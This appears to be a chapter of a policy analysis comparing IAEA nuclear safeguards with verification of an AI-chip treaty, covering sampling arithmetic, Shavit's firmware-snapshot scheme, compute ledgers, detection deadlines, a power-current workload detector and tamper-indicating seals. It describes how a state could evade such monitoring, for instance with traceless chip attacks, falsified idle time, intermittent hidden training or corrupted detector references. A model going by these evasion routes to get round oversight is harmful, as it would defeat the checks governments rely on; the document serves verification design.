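As objects, AI chips resemble cans much more than they resemble acid in a tank. Suppose a register lists 10 million of them, and a state has removed or altered enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. In the worked example of the previous section, that took 32,150 H100-equivalents for 90 days, and fell by two-thirds with each year of progress in algorithms. If every chip on the register is an H100, the formula gives these samples:

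| Chips the state needs (D) | Checks for 90% | Checks for 50% | Checks for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,150 | 717 | 216 | 70 |
| 10,717, after one year | 2,149 | 647 | 209 |
| 3,572, after two years | 6,445 | 1,941 | 625 |

For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors had to check 44% of the plutonium cans but only 0.007% of the chips, because the state needs so many chips. When D is large, the sample needed for a 90% chance is about 2.3 × N/D. After five years, when the state in the example would need only about 130 chips, inspectors would have to check about 176,000. If D were 16, the cluster size above which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring, they would have to check 1.34 million, or 13% of the chips on the register.

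Ten million chips is a round number. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) used the same figure and put it at more than five times the world's stock in 2022. The stock has grown since, and nobody keeps an official register of it. Any error in the figure changes the required sample proportionally, so a register of 20 million chips would need twice as many checks. Chips missing from the register cannot be selected, however large the sample.

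Inspectors need about the same total number of checks whether they treat the world as one register or as ten countries with a million chips each. Each country would need 72 checks at the first threshold, or 720 in all. This assumes that a country would have to take all 32,150 chips from within its own borders. If ten governments contributed 3,215 each, a sample of 72 chips per country would have only about a 21% chance of catching any given government, though inspectors would still have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the ten. They would then have to realise that they had found part of a larger scheme.

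False alarms matter more with chips than one might expect from the small samples, because a test that works well on cans may be too inaccurate for thousands of circuit boards. If the test wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand, inspecting 6,445 chips would lead to about six accusations against a compliant state.

### Shavit's inspectorate

Shavit did this arithmetic in 2023 for a scheme that would detect prohibited training as well as missing or altered hardware. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and keep a short fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced each one. Finding one chip with a fingerprint from a prohibited run would be enough to expose that run.

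The number of chips to check in each inspection period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

Here p is the desired detection probability, C is the total number of chips, and H is the number of operations in the prohibited run. The variable a is the number of operations one chip performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days. Tm is the inspection period in days, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

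This formula is close to the IAEA's. H/(a·T) is the number of chips in the run, so dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term with the exponential is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days, that chance is 95%. This term lowers the chance of detection in the same way as an identification probability below one. The last factor, Tm/T, accounts for a long run passing through several rounds of inspection.

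A cheater gains little from using fewer chips for longer. Halving the number of chips makes each check half as likely to find one, but it also gives inspectors twice as many rounds of checks. Shavit calculates that a longer run improves the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

Shavit considered a training run of about 10^25 operations and assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each about three times as fast as an H100 and working at full speed. The run would take about 38,000 chip-days, or 1,270 chips for a month. To have a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, or 19,000 a month. Shavit supposed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators brought them to a central site. At 1,000 chips each, the checks would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

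The comparison made large-scale inspection look feasible, and it has held up surprisingly well. For the run of 10^26 operations in the worked example, with H100s at 40% utilisation, the same equation gives only about 3,060 checks a year. Smaller runs require far more checks. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among 10 million H100s, inspectors would have to check 2.4 million chips a year. Shavit expected the number of checks needed to catch a run that reaches any fixed capability to grow as chips became faster and algorithms more efficient, and suggested that inspectors might concentrate on runs near the frontier.

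The rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector is the least certain number in the estimate. That is about four per working day, which seems reasonable for reading a serial number and collecting fingerprints. Checking for physical tampering might take far longer. If each inspector could check only 100 chips a year, the inspectorate would grow to 2,320 people, more than eight times the size of the IAEA's.

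The scheme also has gaps that more inspectors would not close. Snapshots from the first H operations of a run don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped at the limit, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice that size. Many chips already sold lack the security features the firmware needs. Inspectors also have no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the state lets inspectors monitor.

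### An attack that leaves no trace

Shavit acknowledges that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's internal security features. The scheme therefore relies on inspectors detecting the tampering afterwards, which Shavit argues is feasible because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide. If tampering can be hidden, the sample sizes above would give a much lower chance of detection than calculated.

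Suppose there is a 30% chance that the state has found a method, such as a reusable flaw or secret key, that leaves no trace for inspectors to find on any chip. If it has not, 717 checks have a 90% chance of detecting a violation. The overall detection probability is therefore 70% of 90%, or 63%. Even checking all 10 million chips would not raise it above 70%.

This differs from an ordinary identification problem, in which the state's method always leaves traces but inspectors sometimes overlook them. If inspectors overlook the traces on 30% of altered chips, independently from one chip to the next, 717 checks give them an 80% chance of detection instead of 90%. They can get back to 90% by checking 1,024 chips, about 300 more. But if the 30% is the chance that one method leaves no traces on any chip, it limits their chance of detection however many chips they check. Such a method has the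 same effect as the badly calibrated instrument in the reprocessing plant, where more measurements repeat the same error.

The ceiling also limits how much anyone can learn from a clean inspection. Suppose a rival government initially sees a 10% chance that the state is cheating. If inspectors check every chip and find nothing, that estimate should fall to about 3%, because the state could still be cheating only by a method that leaves no trace. Repeating the inspection the next year with the same techniques should not lower the estimate further.

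An agreement that promises 90% detection has to keep the chance of an attack that leaves no trace below 10%. If experts could reduce that chance to 5%, a sample of 916 chips would be enough. Experts can't estimate the chance from inspection results, because a perfectly successful attack produces the same results as compliance. The estimate has to come from people who try to break the chips and from tests of how reliably tampering can be detected.

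Inspectors could also use several methods that fail for different reasons. If a state had a 30% chance of defeating each of two independent methods, it would have a 9% chance of defeating both, and the ceiling on detection probability would rise from 70% to 91%. I doubt that two methods would be independent against a government, since a laboratory good enough to beat one is more likely than average to beat the other.

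Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than chip inspectors, at least with plutonium in cans, because a state that removes the metal has to imitate its weight, heat and radiation in every can it empties. But if a state extracts a reusable key from one chip, it may have nothing to disguise on the other 32,149.

### Accounting for chip-hours

A chip can be present and intact but still be running a prohibited job. Inspectors could use Shavit's snapshots to detect this, or they could require the owner to account for every hour of computing, much as a reprocessing plant accounts for every kilogram of plutonium. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have worked out such an accounting system for AI companies that want to show they have slowed the development of more capable models.

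The company would log every job on its chips, recording the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the period, and the person or customer responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. It would also estimate how much of its computing power had been idle. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. In Dean and Larsen's example, research on capabilities uses 64% of the company's computing power and 7% is idle.

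An outside auditor has to confirm that the visible chips did what the ledger records and that the company has no other chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any attempt to slow AI development needs both checks, because otherwise a company can do the forbidden work on chips nobody is watching.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their proposal too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error within about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. In the blog post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were not very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% is best read as a target.

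An error of 6% would be a good result for a company that wants to show it has cut its capabilities research from two-thirds of its computing power to a fifth, but it is poor for detecting a single secret training run by a state. If the error is 6% of the total, a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents leaves 60,000 in doubt, enough to complete nearly two runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A fleet of 10 million leaves 600,000 in doubt, or about 19 times the threshold of 32,150, which is worse than the reprocessing plant's standard error of 10 SQ. The error is smaller than one threshold only in fleets below about 536,000 H100-equivalents.

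The ledger would also let a dishonest operator hide chip use by adjusting its reported idle time to keep material unaccounted for (MUF) low. Companies do have spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that have not started work, and an auditor would struggle to prove that a particular rack was idle last month. An operator that falsely reported 3% of a million-chip fleet as idle would free 30,000 chips. Frequent reports would not average out the false figure if the operator repeated it every fortnight.

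With computers, though, much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what the computing time was used for. A plant can't weigh its plutonium exactly, whereas computers can log their hours of use very precisely. Better instruments would not settle whether an experiment on training data counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that "capabilities" research is hard to define crisply, and they worry that companies will misclassify work without intending to deceive.

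Auditors can return to sampling for that. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 projects labelled as outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the computing in that category, 30 picks would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. As with the cans, these are only the chances of selection, and somebody would still have to recognise that a description was misleading.

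Auditors would also want a measurement that does not come from the operator's own logs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines one candidate, which compares the electric current supplied to a chip with a reference for the work its owner has declared. The paper also considers the effect of an incomplete or corrupt reference. This is especially important if the state under inspection supplies the reference, because a false one would mislead inspectors about every chip they compared with it.

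## How soon a diversion must be detected

Sampling gives inspectors a good chance of finding a diversion, but not necessarily in time. If an inspector discovers that 8 kg of plutonium left a store a year ago, the warning comes too late to be useful. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon parts, and tries to inspect often enough to detect a diversion before then. For AI chips, the equivalent time can range from minutes to years, depending on how many chips the state takes and whether it already has the model it wants.

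### Conversion times and the goals built on them

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA paired these estimates, called conversion times, with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

| Material diverted | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Oxides and other compounds of these, including fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
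| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that the state already has every workshop it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They exclude the time to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon afterwards.

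For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest conversion time, so a state that works faster could finish before the diversion must be detected. For metal, the goal is at least three times the conversion time. Suppose inspectors visit on the first of every month and a state needs ten days to make the parts. If it takes the metal just after a visit, it finishes almost three weeks before the next one. Even if it took the metal on a random day, inspectors would have only a one-in-three chance of visiting during those ten days.

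Cochran tested the estimated conversion time for metal, 7–10 days, against the Hiroshima bomb. He calculated that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had probably not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. The last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing two days for the journey from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos must have made them in nine days or less. Cochran therefore accepted the estimate as reasonable but found the one-month goal "puzzling". He wanted the IAEA to set each goal at the lower end of the conversion time, which would mean about a week for metal and compounds. He noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency was short of money and member states resisted.

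He thought even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work, so more frequent visits would not have satisfied him. He would have barred states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity (SQ) of separated plutonium or unirradiated high-enriched uranium.

A state can also do much of the slow work before it touches any safeguarded material. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a crude, secretly built reprocessing plant. Construction would take four to six months, but the plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after it started up. Inspectors who counted the used fuel every month would find nothing missing during construction, and would then have about a week to detect the diversion. Cochran argued that if a state already has a declared reprocessing plant, even a pilot-size one, the IAEA should apply the shorter conversion time for separated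 plutonium to the state's used fuel, because the state could probably divert separated plutonium from the plant undetected.

### Targets for each state

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and said it should roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it as "an estimate of the time available for detection" of a step towards weapons material. Planners use this estimate to decide how often to inspect. The change removed a deadline that inspectors could be seen to miss. The glossary's chapter on safeguards concepts also no longer includes the three goals, although its conversion times are unchanged.

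The new definition reflects a change in how the IAEA plans inspections. Under the Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, the type of plant and the material in it determined how often inspectors came. The IAEA assumed in these criteria that any state might have the means to finish a bomb. By 2001 it could accept longer detection times only in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material. In the early 2000s it began writing a separate plan for each state, starting with those states, and in 2011 it began extending the plans to others.

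To write a plan, analysts work out the plausible ways the state could acquire one SQ of metal. For example, the state might divert used fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and make the metal at a hidden site. The analysts then set the inspectors' performance targets. They consider the state's industry and practical matters, such as whether inspectors can arrive at short notice or receive data remotely. They do not judge whether the state intends to build a bomb.

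This is a sensible use of a small budget, since a country with one research reactor and no way to separate plutonium probably needs longer than one with a full nuclear industry. But the plan is internal, so other governments cannot easily tell whether the inspectors met their targets. The plan also depends on knowing what the state can do.

Both drawbacks would be hard for rivals to accept in an agreement on AI chips. The United States and China would each want to know how long the other could cheat before anyone noticed, and would be unlikely to rely on a confidential analysis for that. A published deadline of the same number of days for both countries would be cruder, but each government could see when the inspectors missed it.

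### Iraq's reactor fuel

In 1990 Iraq planned to exploit the interval between inspections. It had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and its research reactors ran on high-enriched uranium under safeguards. According to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Iraq's secret enrichment plants were still far from producing weapons material when it invaded Kuwait that August. In the middle of the month, its leaders therefore ordered a crash programme to use the reactor fuel instead. Scientists were to extract the uranium, enrich some of it further, and build a bomb within six months.

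According to an article in the IAEA *Bulletin*, the agency inspected the Tuwaitha research centre, where the reactors stood, twice a year. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had meant to divert all their high-enriched uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990. The IAEA estimated that a fully prepared state needed at most three weeks to convert the fresh fuel and three months for the irradiated fuel. Such a state could have finished by February 1991, while the next twice-yearly inspection would have come around May.

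The quantities may explain why inspectors visited so rarely. The Middle East Policy Council lists almost 14 kg of fresh uranium from Russia, about 12 kg of lightly irradiated uranium from France and another half-kilogram of fresh French material. Even if all of it had been 93% enriched, as the French material was, it would have contained about 24.5 kg of uranium-235. One SQ is 25 kg, and the detection goals applied to the diversion of a full SQ, although a shortfall of half a kilogram would not have mattered to a bomb designer. The IAEA's 2022 glossary partly corrects this by allowing inspectors to treat the removal of a smaller amount as an abrupt diversion if it is a large fraction of what the state has declared.

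Iraq was several months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991, and Albright judges that it was unlikely to have had a device before the summer or the end of the year. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) likewise concludes that the project, which aimed at one or two weapons, would have finished no sooner than 1991. If Iraq had taken the fuel in late 1990 and the war had not intervened, an inspection in May would probably have found it missing before the bomb was ready, though perhaps only a few weeks before. Iraq needed much longer than the IAEA's conversion times assumed, which would have made up for an inspection interval that was much too long.

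The inspections gave accurate results. The London Review of Books (1991) reported that the IAEA had found no evidence of a breach in November 1990, and that after the May 1991 inspection its officers said nobody had diverted the safeguarded fuel. The November count could not have revealed what the government planned to do with the fuel afterwards. The outside world learned of the crash programme only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the ministry that ran the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

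Iraq's case does not clearly support tailoring plans to each state. Based on what Iraq had declared in 1990, analysts would have concluded that it had no enrichment industry, and they might have allowed more time to detect a diversion than the standard goals do. A fixed one-month goal for any stock close to one significant quantity (SQ) would have worked better.

### Sudden losses, slow losses and random visits

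Iraq's plan, if carried out, would have been an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once. In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up to an SQ between two full stocktakings. Inspectors check for abrupt diversion by visiting between stocktakings to see that no large amount is missing. They check for protracted diversion by comparing the books with measurements over the whole period. They need both methods because a yearly balance comes too late to catch a state that needs ten days, and a monthly visit may not detect the loss of a few hundred grams. Cochran estimates that at a large reprocessing plant, a state could hide the loss of an SQ in the measurement error within about a month.

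Inspectors can make abrupt diversion riskier without travelling more often if they come at random and at short notice. Under a fixed schedule of two visits a year, a state that acts just after a visit has a guaranteed six months. If the visits are completely random but still average two a year, the chances are different:

| Time the state needs | Chance of a visit, fixed schedule | Chance of a visit, random schedule |
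|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 15% |
| 3 months | 0% | 39% |
| Just over 6 months | 100% | 63% |

Random visits work better than fixed ones against a state that cheats quickly, but they work worse against one that cheats slowly, since inspectors may by chance stay away for a year. An agency worried about both could keep one fixed visit and make the others random.

The annual probability of detection can be misleading, because a high value doesn't mean that inspectors will find a diversion quickly. Suppose inspectors check a site every month, a diversion begins just after a check, and each later check has a 20% chance of revealing it. The chance that they miss it 12 times in a row is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%, so they have a 93% chance of finding it within a year. But they would take five months on average to find it, with only a 49% chance of finding it within three months and a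 20% chance within one. To have a 90% chance within three months, each check would need a 54% chance of success.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but inspectors who use the same flawed test every month may miss the same diversion every month. It also assumes that the evidence persists. Plutonium that has left a store is still missing at the next visit, unless the state borrows some from elsewhere for the day. If a state could use the material for three months and then put it back unchanged, the last nine checks of the year would find nothing, and the chance of detection would stay at 49%. A state can do roughly this with a chip, though not with the plutonium in a bomb.

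### How long a state needs with diverted chips

For chips, the counterpart of conversion time is how long a state needs, after it takes them out of permitted use, to obtain whatever the agreement forbids. The training run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example requires about 2.9 million chip-days, so the time depends on how many H100s, or their equivalent, the state diverts:

| H100-equivalents diverted | Time to complete the run |
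|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 32,150 | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 321,500 | 9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days |

A state that diverts ten times as many chips finishes its first model in about a tenth of the time. Stealing 80 kg of plutonium instead of 8 kg does not speed up a first bomb in the same proportion, because the state still has to cast and machine the metal. The shortest times in the table are probably unachievable, since very large groups of chips lose efficiency as they exchange data, especially between buildings. But a cautious verifier of chips would still assume times close to the fastest a state could manage, as the IAEA does with its conversion times.

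By the same arithmetic, if inspectors established every 30 days what every chip had been doing, a state would need about 96,500 chips to complete the run between two inspections. With weekly inspections, it would need about 413,000. The right interval therefore depends on the largest number of chips a state could redirect at once. Inspections every seven weeks would be enough for a country with 50,000 chips in total, but a country with a million would need them every two or three days. Better algorithms would shorten these intervals. If the computation needed for the same performance fell by two-thirds a year, 32,150 chips could complete an equivalent run in 30 days after one year of progress, and in 10 days after two.

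The need to break the chips' protections may give inspectors more time to detect a diversion. If a technician needs an hour to alter each chip, altering 32,150 chips at 100 workbenches running day and night would take about 13 days. Inspectors might notice empty racks or chips with opened packages during that time. The state could start training on the first chips before it had altered the last, so the full run would be delayed by somewhat less than 13 days. If the state had a secret key that worked on every chip of the same design, breaking the protections would add almost no delay. By analogy with the IAEA's assumptions, a verifier should suppose that the state has already rehearsed the attack and has its training data and software ready.

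Chip-time is also open to protracted diversion, because developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume training later. A state could use 32,150 chips on a forbidden run for three days out of every thirty and finish in two and a half years, with every chip in its place whenever inspectors came. By then the model might be out of date, but with 100,000 chips the same schedule would take less than ten months. Only a record of the chips' work, such as Shavit's snapshots or a ledger of chip-hours, could reveal the accumulating run.

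Short-notice inspections are less useful for AI chips than for a plutonium store, because an operator can stop a computing job in seconds. An inspector who arrives within a few hours may still catch a state that has moved chips to another site or opened them, since the state needs time to undo this.

### When the model already exists

A state that starts with a trained model needs far less time. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, to train R1-Zero from V3, and more chips could presumably have done it faster. Eight days is about the conversion time of plutonium metal. A state could therefore finish between monthly visits, which is the same weakness Cochran found in the IAEA's goal.

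Using a finished model involves almost no conversion. The operator copies it to the chips and starts it, which takes minutes or perhaps hours. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a state with a finished bomb in storage, a case the IAEA's timeliness goals were not meant to cover. Inspectors could not realistically detect the diversion before the state had a working system, so they could only limit how long the forbidden use continued.

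The tolerable delay in detecting a diversion depends on how the chips are used. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s running a large model produced half a million word fragments a second, or about 43 billion in a day and 1.3 trillion in a month. Stopping a dangerous long research project after a day might prevent most of the harm, but a day might be too late for a cyberattack. A rule that covered running models as well as training them would therefore need a detection time measured in hours. No schedule of visits can provide that, so the rule would require instruments that monitor the chips continuously.

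### An alarm within seconds

In November 2026 Tom Kimpson tested such an instrument in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a probe around a power cable supplying a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran finished AI models (inference), trained models and did other computing. The detector learned only from current recorded during the declared work, inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

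The detector examined the current in overlapping five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches looked wrong. The test day contained 188 usable episodes in which the chip switched from declared inference to hidden training, for between five seconds and four minutes. The detector found all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the start of training to the alarm. In 47 of the episodes an alarm was already on when the training began, and Kimpson counted these as detected but left them out of the median delay.

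During 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, the detector raised one false alarm. That rate is low for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day. If each took one person ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 people would have to be working at all times.

However, a single alarm in 8.8 hours gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. Under the standard statistical model for rare, independent events, it is compatible with anything from about 0.003 to 0.63 alarms an hour, or roughly 300 to 63,000 an hour for 100,000 chips.

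The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm occurred during that time. It ran declared inference for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms in that period, but by Kimpson's calculation a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour would be compatible with that result. A second detector, which did learn from examples of training, raised three false alarms in the same period. A chip in a commercial data centre spends much of its time on inference, so the false-alarm rate during inference matters most, but the experiment collected the least data on it.

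A longer trial could show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once a year per chip. It would need three chip-years without a false alarm, which a verifier could get by watching 100 chips for about 11 days. But even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 270 a day across 100,000 chips.

Inspectors need not treat every alarm separately, though. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 190 new false alarms a minute, and if the alarms were independent, that number would rarely fall far outside 150 to 230. A forbidden run that started on 32,150 chips would set off tens of thousands of alarms within seconds. Inspectors could also wait, because a 90-day run is only about 1% complete after the first day. They could ignore brief alarms and investigate groups of chips that had spent an unusually large share of the day in alarm. Detection within three seconds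 is much faster than they need for training on this scale. Speed would matter more for detecting forbidden use of an existing model, but the experiment did not test that, and a forbidden model doing inference might look much like a permitted one.

Pooling works only if false alarms are independent, and many probably would not be. When Kimpson left idle time out of the declared work used as training data, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. If a company updated its software across a whole fleet, the update might set off false alarms on every chip at once. The signal also drifted, and in a rough check, a detector trained on a few minutes of inference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors would have to record declared work over several days and repeat the recordings whenever the work changed.

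They would have to supervise those recordings too. Kimpson showed that a detector based on badly chosen recordings can miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. An operator can cause a similar failure by training a model while the recordings are being made. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the chips are being used as declared. He recommends regularly testing the detector with known training that closely resembles what an operator might try to hide.

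The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than even the leading models of 2020. The operator tried several ways of disguising training but, unlike a government, did not adjust them in response to the detector. The detection rate of 188 out of 188 was therefore achieved against a fairly unsophisticated opponent. Kimpson also assumed that the operator could not touch the probe. In a data centre that belongs to the state under inspection, inspectors would have to leave their probes, cables and recorders behind for weeks at a time and be able to tell on their return whether anyone had interfered with them.

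## How IAEA seals work and how well they resist tampering

IAEA inspectors use seals to protect the cameras and detectors they leave in governments' nuclear plants for months at a time, and to avoid having to remeasure material they have already measured. A seal can be as small as a coin. It should show whether someone has opened the container or instrument it closes, but it doesn't keep anyone out. One American team found a way to defeat every seal it tested, usually in under a minute. The IAEA still relies on seals, partly because inspectors can combine them with cameras and remeasure the material if they have doubts.

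### What an intact seal saves

By itself, an inspector's measurement of a can of plutonium shows only what was in the can that day. If a seal shows that nobody has opened the can since, the measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this assurance "continuity of knowledge."

In the earlier example of a store with 500 cans of plutonium, inspectors had to measure 219 cans for a 90% chance of detecting that the state had emptied four. Suppose that after one full measurement they put the cans into 25 cabinets of 20 and seal each cabinet. On later visits they can check 25 seals instead of measuring 219 cans. Inspectors can't save much more work by sampling the seals, because the state needs to open only one cabinet to take four cans. For a 90% chance of picking that cabinet, inspectors would have to check 23 of the 25.

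According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors also use seals during a stocktaking to avoid counting the same item twice. If they cannot measure an item that day, they can seal it and measure it later. They also seal their own instruments and working papers.

In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field that year, or about one for every eight seals. The IAEA reported 27,900 verified seals for 2021, so the number has fallen by about 14%.

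### The container, the fastening and the seal

A seal is one part of what the IAEA calls a sealing system, which also includes the container and the means of attaching the seal to it, such as a loop of wire. Inspectors have to examine all three, since someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact.

The container can be the hardest part to examine. Casks of used reactor fuel are too heavy to lift, so inspectors can run a seal between the cask and something immovable. If the seal is intact, the cask has not moved and they need not check its underside. In Canada in 2024, inspectors also used a laser mapping system to verify the casks. At some stores, the IAEA uses a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a defined area, instead of sealing each cask. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness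 and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

The IAEA has used its traditional metal seal since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how it works. The inspector passes a multistranded wire around the item, threads it through a small metal base and snaps a double copper cap onto the base. The cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces, which the IAEA records before the seal goes on. At a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to Vienna. Staff there check that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it.

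The metal seal is cheap and simple and needs no power, but inspectors cannot finish verifying it on site. If someone has replaced it with a good copy, inspectors may not find out until after they have left the country. That delay takes up part of the detection time, which is already short for plutonium metal. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) lists verification in the field among the features that newer materials and technology had made possible.

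Its successor, the field verifiable passive seal, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has unique patterns etched into its parts. An inspector can attach it without tools. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader, which sends them to headquarters along with the seal's location. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the pictures on the spot. The reader also logs who attached and checked the seal and when, details that inspectors used to record by hand. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals, and in mid-2025 it was still replacing them gradually.

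Another passive design, the Cobra seal, uses a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire. Some of the fibres are cut inside the seal, and light shining through the bundle forms a distinctive pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they attach the seal and compare it with a new photograph on later visits. As with the new passive seal, they can check the seal without removing it.

A passive seal can show at most that someone has opened the container since the last visit, while an electronic seal also shows when. A battery-powered circuit continuously monitors a loop, often an optical fibre, and logs each time the loop opens or closes. The seal protects the log cryptographically, so inspectors can tell if someone has altered the data or substituted a different seal. They can read the log on site or, where the state agrees, receive it remotely. If inspectors visit once a year, they might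 not learn for almost a year that someone had opened a passive seal, whereas an electronic seal that reports daily could alert them the next day.

For years the IAEA's main electronic seal was the Electronic Optical Sealing System. The agency has begun replacing it with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. Its name suggests that it uses asymmetric cryptography, in which a device signs its data with a secret key, and anyone with only the matching public key can confirm that the data is genuine but cannot forge it. This would be useful when a state wants to read the same seal as the inspectors.

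Electronic equipment can also maintain continuity of knowledge when inspectors cannot travel. The IAEA credits cameras, electronic seals and other unattended instruments with doing so in Ukraine, where the war restricted access to some plants. It reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and automatic instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. It calculates this figure as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of times it used a system. The figure therefore measures reliability, and a seal defeated without a trace would count as a success.

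### Testing, sharing and doubling the equipment

Before the IAEA uses a new seal, the agency or outside experts assess its vulnerability to attack, separately from checking that it works as designed. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* says that a seal needs a positive assessment before deployment, and that a negative one can waste years of development and a good deal of member states' money. The paper therefore recommends that assessors work with the designers from the start, an approach the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998.

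The IAEA also shares some equipment with the states and operators it inspects. Sweden, for example, plans to bury its used reactor fuel in a deep repository. Casks would leave the packaging plant under seal, and someone would have to verify and remove the seals on arrival, about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application, verification and removal by State operators* (2017) argues that sending inspectors for every arrival would heavily burden the IAEA, and considers letting the operators do the work instead.

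That would put the evidence in the hands of the party under inspection. The IAEA therefore authorises equipment for a specific shared use and agrees procedures meant to keep its conclusions independent. If someone has compromised a component that the equipment's security depends on, the agency can't use the data to draw conclusions. Electronic seals are better suited to sharing than the old metal ones, because the operator can close and open them without being able to rewrite the log.

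The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures, such as a seal and a camera, where measuring the material again would be difficult. In the year to June 2025, for example, it approved a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. A second seal of the same design would add much less protection than a different kind of measure, because someone who has learned to defeat one seal can probably defeat the other.

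There will be no second chance to measure used fuel once an operator has welded it into a canister for burial, because nobody will want to reopen the canister. For Finland's repository, the IAEA and the European Commission are developing software that compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards instruments almost as soon as they arrive. If the records match, the software can notify the operator that welding may begin.

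### What happened when a laboratory attacked 244 seals

Roger Johnston's team ran the most extensive published tests of seals, first at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later at Argonne, another government laboratory. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) defines defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Only cutting the seal off does not count, because an inspector would notice that it was broken or missing.

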